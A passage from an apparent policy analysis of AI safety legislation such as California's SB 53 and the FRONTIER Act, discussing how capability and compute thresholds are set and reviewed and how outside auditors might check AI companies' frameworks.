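| Anthropic's June framework | Defines the risks to assess | Each covered developer | Independent evaluators | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may update guidance |
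| Anthropic's October draft | Decides when a court can block a model | No government standard | Evaluators who certify themselves | Stronger standards need Congress |

Legislatures control the harm figures and companies control most of the capability thresholds, so the two can easily stop matching. A developer can raise its threshold quickly, while a legislature may take years to change a dollar figure. LawAI recommends that laws require periodic reviews and assign updates of definitions to a body with the necessary information and expertise. SB 53 provides for annual reviews, but only of which models and developers it covers.

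Compute thresholds need to be reviewed because they can miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that SB 53's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, which is the wrong restriction if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing.

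*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report published in November, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. It argues that letting companies choose their own thresholds is reasonable at first, because they have most of the technical expertise, provided that public bodies can verify their claims. The report leaves several decisions to California, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also calls for stronger outside evaluation and more information about serious incidents.

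More detailed frameworks would help most if companies had to explain in them how a test score relates to the statutory harm. California could then compare companies' assumptions about the same attackers, and ask why one treated a 5% success rate against a power company as dangerous while another set its threshold at 50%. This evidence would also give legislators a better basis for setting a common capability threshold later.

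The federal government may set some standards sooner. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may have to start by checking each company against its own rules, as under SB 53. They could later reject a capability threshold as too high only if the standards cover the thresholds themselves and not just the procedures for following them.
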